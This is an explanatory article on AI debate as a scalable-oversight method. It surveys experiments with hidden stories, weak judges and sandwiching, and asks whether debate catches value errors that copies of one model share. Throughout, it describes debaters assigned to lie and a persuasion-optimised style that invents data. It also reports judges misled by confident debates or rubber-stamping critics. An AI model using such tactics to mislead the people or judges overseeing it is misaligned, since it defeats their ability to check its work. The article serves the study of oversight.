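# Do AI debate experiments test for value errors that the debaters share?

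## How a debate experiment works, and what a shared value error is

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue against each other over a question, and a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do decides which is right. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can give accurate feedback to a stronger system. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which works when the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Raters often cannot do this for a legal contract of several thousand pages. Proponents of debate hope that an opponent as able as the contract's author will find the faulty clause and show it to the raters.

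Researchers have run debates on reading comprehension, mathematics, science and moral questions. In most of these experiments, they score the judge against answers they already know, which shows whether debate helps the judge reach those answers. Whether the score could also show that both debaters hold the same mistaken view of what is good or acceptable depends on how the experiment is designed and what counts as such a mistake.

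### The debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the game in its simplest form. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to prefer whoever said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. After training on many such games, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, and that answer should be one it could have defended.

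In their example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has not seen every consideration for and against the two places. A debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, and its result serves as evidence about the whole tree. At each step, the debater whose turn it is chooses the branch that most damages the opponent's case.

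Debate rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Leike and colleagues (2018) soon asked, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, whether it holds outside domains where people can easily check the facts.

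The proposal can also be stated mathematically, with the judge as a fast procedure H that takes a question q and returns yes or no. Alone, the judge can settle only questions that such a procedure can answer directly. If an AI system, Alice, can supply an answer x for the judge to check, the method extends to questions where some x makes H(q, x) return yes. If an opponent, Bob, can then reply with any y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that Alice has an answer the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds a quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

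This result depends on two idealisations that matter for shared errors. The debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can search every possible reply, whereas a trained model searches only the replies it is likely to produce. The judge is limited but makes no mistakes.

The two debaters are usually copies of one model, because a debater that is much stronger than its opponent can tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed using the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, for both debaters and training them by self-play, as developers of Go programs had done. When one debater improves, so does the other. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) kept self-play in a later formal version of debate, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)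 describes debate as a contest between two copies of an AI. More recently, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides.

Using two copies of the same model makes the debaters equally strong, but it gives both of them any mistaken preferences encoded in the weights. Irving and colleagues also considered letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies trivial to discover. But a debater that does not recognise its own mistake is not lying, and an opponent with the same mistake would find nothing in the activations to object to.

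### The parts of an experiment

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks with large language models in every role. Their set-up has the parts found in most debate experiments. Each debate starts with a question from an existing test and two candidate answers, one correct and one wrong. Each debater argues for one answer, and the arguments they write over three rounds form the transcript. The debaters also reason privately, but the judge never sees that reasoning. The judge, which in many runs is a weaker model than the debaters, reads the transcript and picks an answer. The experimenters then check the pick against the answer key, the independently known correct answers.

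The share of correct picks means little without a comparison condition. The simplest is to have the judge answer without help. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer before the debate and again after it. The most common comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one, and the judge may question it before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the format to a 2023 paper by Michael and colleagues and notes that it resembles ordinary use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In the main experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant argues for the correct answer in one run and the incorrect answer in another, which imitates training on ratings from people who cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They concede that this probably makes consultancy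 easy to beat.

In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose which answers to defend, and both may defend the same one. For their experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, reasoning that if an honest debater beats every liar, a system trained to play well would become honest. Most later experiments have also assigned sides. Kenton and colleagues also examined what they call open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would have given anyway and its opponent must defend the other. They left a version in which both debaters choose freely to future work.

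When an experimenter assigns the sides, two copies of a model that agree about everything still produce a transcript full of disagreement. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards one position and express it in different words. The disagreement in the transcript is therefore partly the experimenter's work, and it is poor evidence that the debaters would have disagreed without assigned sides.

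A related design needs no existing answer key. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed to "sandwich" a model between people who are less capable than it at a task and people who are more capable. The less capable group supervises the model, with whatever aids the researchers can devise, and tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgements. People who cannot program might supervise a coding model, with software engineers as the reference, or people who speak only English might supervise a model that translates into French. Kenton and colleagues describe their design as a simplified sandwiching experiment, with fixed labels in place of the experts. This simplification is a drawback for questions of value, because Cotra's proposal was meant for "fuzzy" tasks such as giving advice, where no list of correct answers exists but an experimenter may still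 be able to name a group whose judgement will serve as the standard.

### Gaps and errors

In 2018 no AI system could out-argue a person in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information the judge lacked, as a substitute for superior intelligence. In their first test, the debaters saw a handwritten digit and the judge saw only a few of its pixels. This is an information gap, meaning that the debaters have seen something the judge has not. In a capability gap, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters reason better or know more about the subject.

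Neither method fully reproduces the gap between people and a far more capable AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes that hiding information from the judge doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning. The real gap will probably include reasoning and persuasiveness as well as information. Using a weak model as the judge comes closer in that respect, but the model may follow arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

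Two parties have a value gap when they rank outcomes differently even though they agree on all the facts. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and allowing for differences between groups. The mention of reflection implies that a person's present choice can be wrong by their own standards, but not that whenever two people differ, one of them must be wrong.

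A value error is a wrong ranking of outcomes, or a missing consideration, judged against a stated standard and not caused by a mistake of fact. The standard might be a professional code, a statute, or the verdict a panel reaches after long deliberation.

A value gap is a difference between two parties' values, whereas a value error is a departure from the standard for sound values. Two debaters with the same value error have no value gap between them. They have a gap with the judge if the judge's values are sound, but not if the judge makes the same error. A debater with sound values and a judge with bad ones also have a value gap, although the debater is making no error. Giving the debaters more information or skill than the judge does not change any of this.

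### Who holds the error

Suppose the manager of a care home asks two AI advisers, both copies of one model, for a new bathing schedule. Both favour having carers bathe residents two at a time in a shared bathroom, which saves a full shift every day compared with bathing them singly behind a closed door. The advisers know that residents will see one another undressed, but they give this no weight. The home's charter, which is the standard here, ranks residents' privacy above a saving of that size. Giving privacy no weight is therefore a value error that the advisers share, and its consequences depend on who else holds it.

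Perhaps only the two advisers share the value error. The manager cares about privacy and would turn the schedule down if she pictured what it involves. But the document is sixty pages long, and when an answer is too long to show the judge, Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters reveal small parts of it. Both advisers reveal the staffing tables because they consider those parts important. If the manager has assigned one of them to defend single bathing, that adviser will argue from what it counts as a reason, such as fewer falls on a wet floor. It has an incentive to bring up privacy if it can predict that she will care, since her vote decides the game. But it may not predict this, in which case her sound values won't affect her decision.

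Suppose the manager also has an AI assistant that reads the schedule and the transcript and lists points of concern. This kind of help is a standard proposal for human raters, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that raters may rely on it too much and defer to a ready answer that comes with a persuasive explanation. If the assistant has the same error as the advisers, perhaps because it runs on the same model, its list will leave out privacy too. The manager's own values are as sound as before, but she has much less chance to apply them. She also has what looks like an independent check, because three systems have now examined the schedule and none has raised a concern about privacy.

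The judge can also share the error. The manager may have trained on crowded hospital wards and regard privacy in the bathroom as a luxury, or the judge may be an AI model with the same leanings as the advisers. Then there is no value gap between any of the participants. An adviser that mentioned privacy would gain nothing, because the judge would not count the point. Only someone outside the procedure, such as a resident's daughter or an inspector with the charter, could identify the mistake.

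Irving and colleagues asked whether debate could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments, and they listed experiments on biased judges and moral questions as future work. They were considering a judge who is wrong and a debater who might correct the judge. When the debaters share the judge's error, nobody can start that correction. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restrict their argument for the safety of a debate-trained research system to questions without value judgements, and they assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough.

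The advisers could also recommend this schedule because of a factual error. Suppose they rank privacy as the charter does but believe, from an old floor plan, that a curtain separates the two baths. Because they are copies with the same floor plan, they may well share the mistake and never debate it. But anyone can check the bathroom, and the advisers would change their recommendation once they learned that there was no curtain. With the value error, they would recommend the same schedule even if they knew everything about the bathroom.

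In practice, value errors are harder to separate from factual ones. The advisers might reply that residents of that age do not mind, which sounds like a value judgement but is a factual claim that can be settled by asking the residents. If the advisers still recommend shared baths after learning that most residents mind a good deal, they are making a value error. Irving and Askell caution that values are entangled with many facts and that builders of machine-learning systems cannot cleanly separate the two. An experimenter studying value errors therefore has to settle the relevant facts and write them into the question, so that the debaters and the judge accept them before the argument starts.

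## Experiments that hide a text from the judge

Many of the best-known debate experiments deliberately keep the judge uncertain about the facts. The debaters have read a short story that the judge has not, and the experimenters count how often the judge answers a question about it correctly. They want to know whether two opponents can convey a fact to someone who can't learn it any other way.

Irving and colleagues first ran a test in which the hidden material was a picture of a handwritten digit. The judge was a program trained to recognise digits from a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels it saw. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% without a debate and 88.9% with one. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. A debater claiming that a 5 was a 6 could not invent pixels. It could only choose real ones that gave a false impression, and its opponent could then reveal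 others that corrected it. In later experiments, the hidden material was a story, and the debaters showed the judge quotations from it.

### The story and the quotation check

The stories come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Each story is about 5,000 words long and takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and each question has four possible answers. Debate experimenters generally use the hard questions, which most people got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the text. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. They gave one debater the correct answer to defend and the other the wrong answer that readers had most often marked as the best decoy. The stories were old science fiction, so the judges had almost no basis for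 choosing an answer before the debate. In 91% of the debates, the judge began with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer.

The debaters then write their arguments over several rounds, and each may support its case with short quotations. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and their website highlighted genuine quotations in yellow. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a program to check quotations. It ignores punctuation and capitalization, and labels a quotation verified if the wording exactly matches the story and unverified if it doesn't. Judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations.

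Suppose a story is about a lighthouse keeper, and the question is why he leaves the lamp dark on the last night. One debater must argue that he has run out of oil, and the other that he wants a smugglers' boat to hit the rocks. The first debater quotes the line "No delivery had come since March", which passes the check because it is in the story. The judge leans towards that answer. The opponent then quotes a later line, "He put the full can back on the shelf and blew out the match." Both quotations are genuine, but a keeper with a full can has not run out of oil, so the judge changes her mind. Her verdict matches the answer key, although she has read only two sentences of the story.

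The check confirms only that the words appear in the story. The line about deliveries was true but misleading, and only an opponent who had read the story could correct the impression it gave. Without the check, though, the first debater could have made up a line about an empty can, and the judge would have had two conflicting claims and no way to test either.

Khan and colleagues measured how much the quotations matter. Compared with the ordinary format, in which debaters both argue and quote, the judge was less accurate when they could only argue and more accurate when they could only quote. The debaters' own arguments therefore helped the wrong answer more than the right one. The researchers kept these arguments in their main experiment because a debate made only of quotations is unnatural for people to read.

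### Debates between people

Parrish and colleagues had already tried debate on QuALITY in two 2022 papers, with people as debaters and judges. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, each debater wrote one argument. In the follow-up, *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, each debater could also reply once to the other. The judges could look at the story for 90 seconds. Those who also read the arguments were not significantly more accurate than those who did not.

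Michael and colleagues changed the setup and got a better result. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They could question the debaters, and they decided when to end the debate.

At the end, each judge gave a probability for each answer and received a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Because of the logarithm, judges score best on average when they report their real confidence. The deduction discourages them from prolonging the debate until they have read much of the story in quotations. On average, the debaters revealed 3.5% of the story.

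In 154 of these debates, the judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time. In 96 consultancies, where human consultants were assigned the wrong answer half the time, the judges were right 74% of the time. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40% of cases.

The researchers read through the sessions in which judges went wrong to find out why. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong reason to present that evidence, but must first notice it. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked something in the story that would have helped.

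The judges' scores are less impressive than their accuracy. A judge who answered 50% at the outset and stopped there would have scored −1. The judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so in consultancies they did worse on average than if they had declined to judge. Confident mistakes lower a logarithmic score heavily, and the judges made a fair number of them. Even among debate verdicts given with at least 95% confidence, only 88% were right.

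Michael and colleagues also replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 and found no detectable difference in judges' accuracy between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did, and it was a poor liar. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the correct one (74%), and an opponent adds little when the consultant's lies are already easy to spot.

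Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why debate helped their judges and not those of Parrish and colleagues. First, their debates had no fixed end, so a debater who lied always had to consider that the opponent might reply. Second, their judges could ask questions. Third, their judges could not look at the story. The earlier judges could skim it for 90 seconds and may have learned more from that than from the arguments, which would have given them little reason to pay attention to the debate.

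The two teams also compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether the arguments improved on what a judge could learn by skimming the story, while Michael and colleagues tested whether adding an opponent improved on a single adviser who might be lying. Both results can therefore be correct. Later experiments with AI debaters suggest that, of the three proposed reasons, the hidden story matters more than the judge's questions or the length of the debate.

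### AI debaters

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in every condition. In their main experiment, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds. Each copy drafted 16 arguments per turn, and another copy, which had not seen the story, picked the one most likely to persuade the judge.

The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a training and testing phase. They selected the 21 without using the answer key, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. In a separate run on 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

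AI judges were less accurate. They were right 76% of the time after debates, 54% after consultancies and 48% with no help. An AI judge that could read the whole story reached 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the accuracy gap between judging with no help and judging with the full story.

With AI judges, debate beat consultancy by 22 points, but consultancy was an easy baseline to beat. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If half the consultants are lying, a judge who believes almost everything will be right about half the time. The ten-point gap among human judges is better evidence, and matches the gap Michael and colleagues found.

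Khan and colleagues also asked what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of drafting and revision, and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater rated E₁ is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)) of its debates against one rated E₂. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts rated 141 points above Claude 2.1 with a single draft, so it should win about 69% of their debates. The ratings depend only on which debater the judge preferred, so the researchers could compute them without an answer key.

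When the researchers then used the answer key to check the judges, they found that judges were more accurate after debates between higher-rated debaters. Greater skill helped a debater more when it was defending the correct answer than when it was defending the wrong one. In consultancy, however, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. The researchers took these results as weak evidence for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least on these questions.

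Their human judges, who watched models debate, did equally well whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. Asking questions is therefore unlikely to explain why Michael and colleagues succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had not, although the debaters in those two studies were people.

The quotations mattered more than the questions. Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire partway through the project, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotations. Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, since otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a rival version of the story. In their trials without a hidden text, debate did not generally help.

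### Training debaters to win

The debaters in these experiments followed written instructions, whereas the original proposal was to train them by self-play. Arnesen and colleagues did train debaters by self-play, using a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on people's verdicts from the earlier experiments. This training made the judge less likely to accept whatever it read and made its stated confidence more accurate.

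The training worked as follows. At each of a debater's turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers let the debate continue from each speech to the end and averaged the judge's final confidence in that side. This average is the speech's reward, r. They then converted the rewards of the two speeches, y₀ and y₁, into a probability that the model ought to prefer the first:

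P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(γr(y₀) − γr(y₁))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and γ, which is 7 for debate, determines how much a difference in reward affects that probability. If the first speech leaves the judge 70% confident on average and the second leaves it 60% confident, the target is a preference of about 67% for the first. Training moves the model's own preference towards the target. This training does not use the answer key, and the model learns only what raises the judge's confidence.

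On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before self-play. The trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story. When the researchers trained consultants in a similar way, the consultants won more often, but the judge became no more accurate. The consultants' second speeches repeated almost all the quotations from their first.

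Arnesen and colleagues then tested which part of a debate helps the judge. Accuracy was 68% in an ordinary consultancy. It was 72% when the judge assessed a separate consultancy for each answer and the researchers averaged the two assessments. It was 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's, and 77% in a full debate.

Most of the benefit of debate in this experiment therefore came from seeing a case for each answer side by side. Replying to the opponent added at most two points, and the researchers found little sign that refutations affected the verdict. One-round debates, in which the debaters could not reply to each other, gave results as accurate as two-round debates. This fits poorly with the idea that debate works because opponents expose each other's lies, though stronger debaters might refute each other more effectively.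 It also makes it less likely that Michael and colleagues succeeded because of the length of their debates. The most likely remaining explanation is that their judges could not read the story and so had to rely on the debaters.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues used the design in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). They improved the instructions that told a model how to argue, without changing its weights. They began with 35 instructions in seven styles, including logic, authority, flattery and deception. Debaters with different instructions competed on QuALITY questions before a judge that could not see the story. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the lower-rated half of the instructions in each style and had a model write variations on the rest. For one style, made up of deliberately bad instructions, they kept the lower-rated half instead, as a check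 on the method. They repeated the process for 20 generations, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

The process had two versions with different goals. In the persuasion version, an instruction was rated on whether it won debates. In the truth version, a pair of instructions was rated jointly on whether the judge chose the correct answer. The experiment compared each version's accuracy on new questions with its accuracy on the training questions. The versions differed most with the smallest model and only three training questions, where accuracy on new questions was 11.67 percentage points lower under the truth version and 2.27 points higher under the persuasion version. With 100 training questions, the drop never exceeded 3 points under either version, and the truth version did slightly better for the middle-sized model. The advantage of the persuasion version therefore comes largely from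 runs with very few training questions.

Reedi and colleagues appear to have dropped the quotation check. Their published prompts give the judge the question, the two positions and the transcript, but don't indicate which quotations are genuine. The starting instructions for the deceptive style include "You invent data", and in one run this style overtook logic in the last two generations. In another run, instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions (a correlation of 0.89). But that comparison included the deliberately bad instructions, which may account for some of the correlation.

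### Supervising a chatbot without a debate

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the main sandwiching experiment of this period, in which the overseers questioned a chat assistant instead of judging a debate. The assistant had 52 billion parameters and was often wrong, and people could question it however they liked. One group answered questions from MMLU, taken largely from practice exams at school, university and professional level. The other answered QuALITY questions with a limit of five minutes each, which was too short to read the story.

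Each group had five members, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. In both groups one person did so well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) that the researchers left that person's results out. They reasoned that sandwiching needs participants who lack something the model can provide. The remaining eight gave these results, as percentages of correct answers:

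| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four participants with the assistant | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Human experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People and the assistant did better together than either did alone, even though the people had no reliable way to tell when the assistant was wrong. They developed their own checks. On MMLU, some asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked it for a quotation and searched the story for the words, a check that Khan and colleagues later automated. They still accepted some false claims that sounded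 plausible. The researchers also told them the correct answer after every question, which an overseer of a more capable system could not expect.

On MMLU, the participants lacked specialist knowledge, which is a capability gap. On QuALITY, they could open the story but had no time to read it, so the assistant had in effect seen text that they had not. Neither task has a value gap, and Bowman and colleagues' framework assumes there is none among the people. They define both the non-experts and the experts as already well aligned, meaning roughly that they are trying to do the task properly.

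In this framework, a model counts as misaligned if it could do the task but performs poorly when asked in a straightforward way. An assistant that gets an exam question wrong despite having the knowledge to get it right is therefore misaligned, whatever its values. The researchers treated the improvement that people obtained by questioning the assistant as evidence of some misalignment. The improvement shows that people can draw out knowledge the assistant does not offer at first, but it provides little evidence about the assistant's values.

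### Where the answer key comes from

The debate results support the claim that debate can convey hidden facts to a judge who could not have found them alone, if the text contains the answer, the judge can trust quotations from it, and an equally well-informed opponent defends the other answer. Under these conditions, human judges have reached 84% accuracy with human debaters and 88% with language models. The claim does not extend to every kind of hidden fact. Michael and colleagues, for instance, doubt that a few quotations could convey a pattern that an expert has learned from thousands of examples.

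In such debates, the experimenters also make sure that somebody argues for the correct answer, which is why Michael and colleagues assigned the sides. If both debaters had misread the story in the same way, one of them would still have had to search it for lines supporting the correct answer, and the judge would have seen those lines.

The correct answer comes from the text. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had chosen the correct answer and agreed that the question was unambiguous. A question that careful readers answer differently because they care about different things would have been unlikely to pass. In the picture experiment, the correct answer was the digit in the picture.

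The debaters' and judge's values therefore don't affect which answer counts as correct. In the lighthouse story, both debaters might think that smugglers deserve to drown, and the judge might agree or be appalled, but the keeper's reason for leaving the lamp dark stays the same. If the question were whether he did wrong, the line about the full can would still be genuine and relevant, but it would not settle the answer, and the experimenters would need a standard from outside the story.

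Michael and colleagues caution that debate might work differently on ethical and political questions. Their judges had to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so they had to guess what the writer meant when a question was ambiguous. When someone uses debate to get advice, there is no such writer. The right reading of an ambiguous question would then depend on the person's own situation, values and goals, which the debaters would need to know already or find out by asking.

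## Experiments in which the judge is weaker but sees everything

A judge who has not read the story lacks facts, which a few good quotations can supply. People who supervise a highly capable AI system will often see its whole answer and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Several teams have therefore let the judge see everything the debaters see but made it less capable than they are, usually by choosing a smaller or older model.

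These experiments resemble the care home case more closely than the hidden stories did, because the manager could have read the whole bathing schedule and no facts were kept from her. Some of the newer experiments also let the debaters choose their own answers, so both can be wrong at once, as the two advisers were. But their mistakes are about mathematics, programming and logic puzzles rather than values.

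### Two answers, one of them correct

When Khan and colleagues ran trials without a hidden text, debate did no better than asking the judge directly. Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the judge in those trials was the same model as the debaters, so the debaters had no more information or ability than the judge.

Six of the nine tasks in Kenton and colleagues' own 2024 experiments had no text hidden from the judge. These covered general knowledge, mathematics, logic, graduate-level science, questions chosen to draw false answers from a model, and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from that model down to the much smaller Gemma 7B. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But on the six tasks without hidden text, weaker judges who read a debate did only slightly better, or no better, than those who answered alone. The researchers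 suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mainly to answer questions.

The experiments also included versions in which the AI chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judge believed the consultant as readily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the correct one. In open debate, where an opponent had to defend the other answer, the judge rejected the first debater's wrong answers much more often, but it also rejected a few more of its correct ones.

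This is encouraging for a developer who fears that training will reinforce a model's existing mistakes. But each question had only two possible answers, one of them correct, so whenever the first debater chose the wrong answer, its opponent had to defend the correct one, regardless of what the opponent believed.

### When both debaters are wrong

Elasky and Nakasako removed that guarantee in a forum report of February 2026, *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight*. Their debaters wrote their own solutions to programming tasks and to ARC-AGI puzzles, which test visual and logical reasoning. In some debates both models proposed solutions, and in others one model proposed a solution and the other criticised it. The judge could accept both solutions or neither. GPT-5-nano judged the larger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B.

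Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and won one. Judges who saw only the proposed solutions generally did at least as well as those who read a debate. In the one comparison that debate won, the debaters had drafted four versions of each speech and used the highest-scoring one. Elasky and Nakasako took this as a hint that training debaters might help.

The worst results came from programming debates between two GPT-5-mini proposers. The judge accepted 30% of the incorrect programs when it saw the programs alone, 39% after two consultancies and 90% after a debate. When both programs were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict after 62% of consultancies but only 11% of debates. The researchers think that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts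 the judge gave when it saw only the programs, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

Two copies of a model that are both wrong almost share an error, although they may be wrong in different ways. In these rounds, their argument made the judge more willing to accept a bad answer. Elasky and Nakasako could measure this harm because both programs had failed automated tests.

### When a critic helps

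Three months later, the same two researchers and a third reported much better results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One model proposed a solution, and a copy of that model acted as critic and chose whether to agree or disagree. The judge then ruled on whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. The problems were 976 competitive-programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI.

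The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for accepting everything. For correct solutions, precision P is the share of the judge's acceptances that are right, and recall R is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for incorrect solutions. A judge that accepted every puzzle solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right about 61% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 0.38.

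Debate helped three of the five pairs of models:

| Problems | Debater and judge | Solved alone, debater and judge (%) | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy and debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74, 65 | +14.0 | 99, 98 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63, 13 | +14.0 | 88, 91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61, 29 | +15.7 | 100, 100 |
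| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68, 59 | +1.4 | 82, 31 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65, 52 | −0.2 | 67, 53 |

The percentages in the last column come from a review of cases that the judge decided correctly. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points.

On the three pairs that improved, most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The rate at which they accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points after a debate, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This matters for training because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to give more like it.

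Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In all five critic-judge pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but two pairs still did not benefit from debate. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic's opinion to summarise. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

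*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the experiment, describes one programming task that shows how a critic can help. A program had to build a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total, s. The proposer's program refused only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node is attached directly to the root. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, saw that they worked and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested testing three nodes with a total of 3, which the program would attempt even though the total must be at least 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

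In another task, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The gpt-oss judge included this case in a table of checks, but it filled in the row using a special rule that the program did not contain. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

In both examples, a small, concrete test settled the objection. On the three pairs that improved, the later speeches rarely changed the verdict. Judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges of the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. Arnesen and colleagues had similarly found that replies to the opponent barely affected accuracy in debates about stories hidden from the judge.

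In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues rewrote the post and added mathematics problems. The new version covers eight combinations of problems and models, five of which improved. One of the new gains is weak. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate beat consultancy here only because the consultant's speeches made the judge worse.

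In the rewritten post, the researchers are also less confident that judges check what critics tell them. For the largest Qwen model, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the problems were harder, but the researchers think the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view. In the May experiment, critics mostly erred by agreeing with a wrong solution, and only occasionally by inventing a fault in a correct one. A critic that misses its copy's mistake is therefore likely to make the judge miss it too, especially since the judge came from the same model family and may have had the same blind spots.

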